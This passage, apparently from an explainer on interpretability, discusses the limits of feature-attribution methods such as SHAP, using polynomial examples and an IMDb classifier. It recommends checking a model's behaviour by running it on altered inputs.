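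So the theorem doesn't apply to the test polynomials when the explanations contain enough numbers to determine all the coefficients. For f₂, a second-order explanation gives six numbers, and the output with all features removed gives the seventh coefficient. First-order explanations may not contain enough numbers. In the fourth section, SHAP gave zero to feature 1 of x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, −1), where the slope in x₁ was −1. It would also give zero if the model ignored the feature.

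For a trained network, we usually can't list the possible terms in advance. The theorem covers the worst case over a class of functions, so attributions may still do better than guessing on some trained networks. The IMDb classifier, for instance, responds to missing sentences almost like a low-order polynomial. But we know this because Zhang and colleagues ran the network on many altered reviews and compared the outputs with a surrogate, not because of the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding which question matters, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether another year of experience would raise someone's predicted wage, we can add a year and run the model again.
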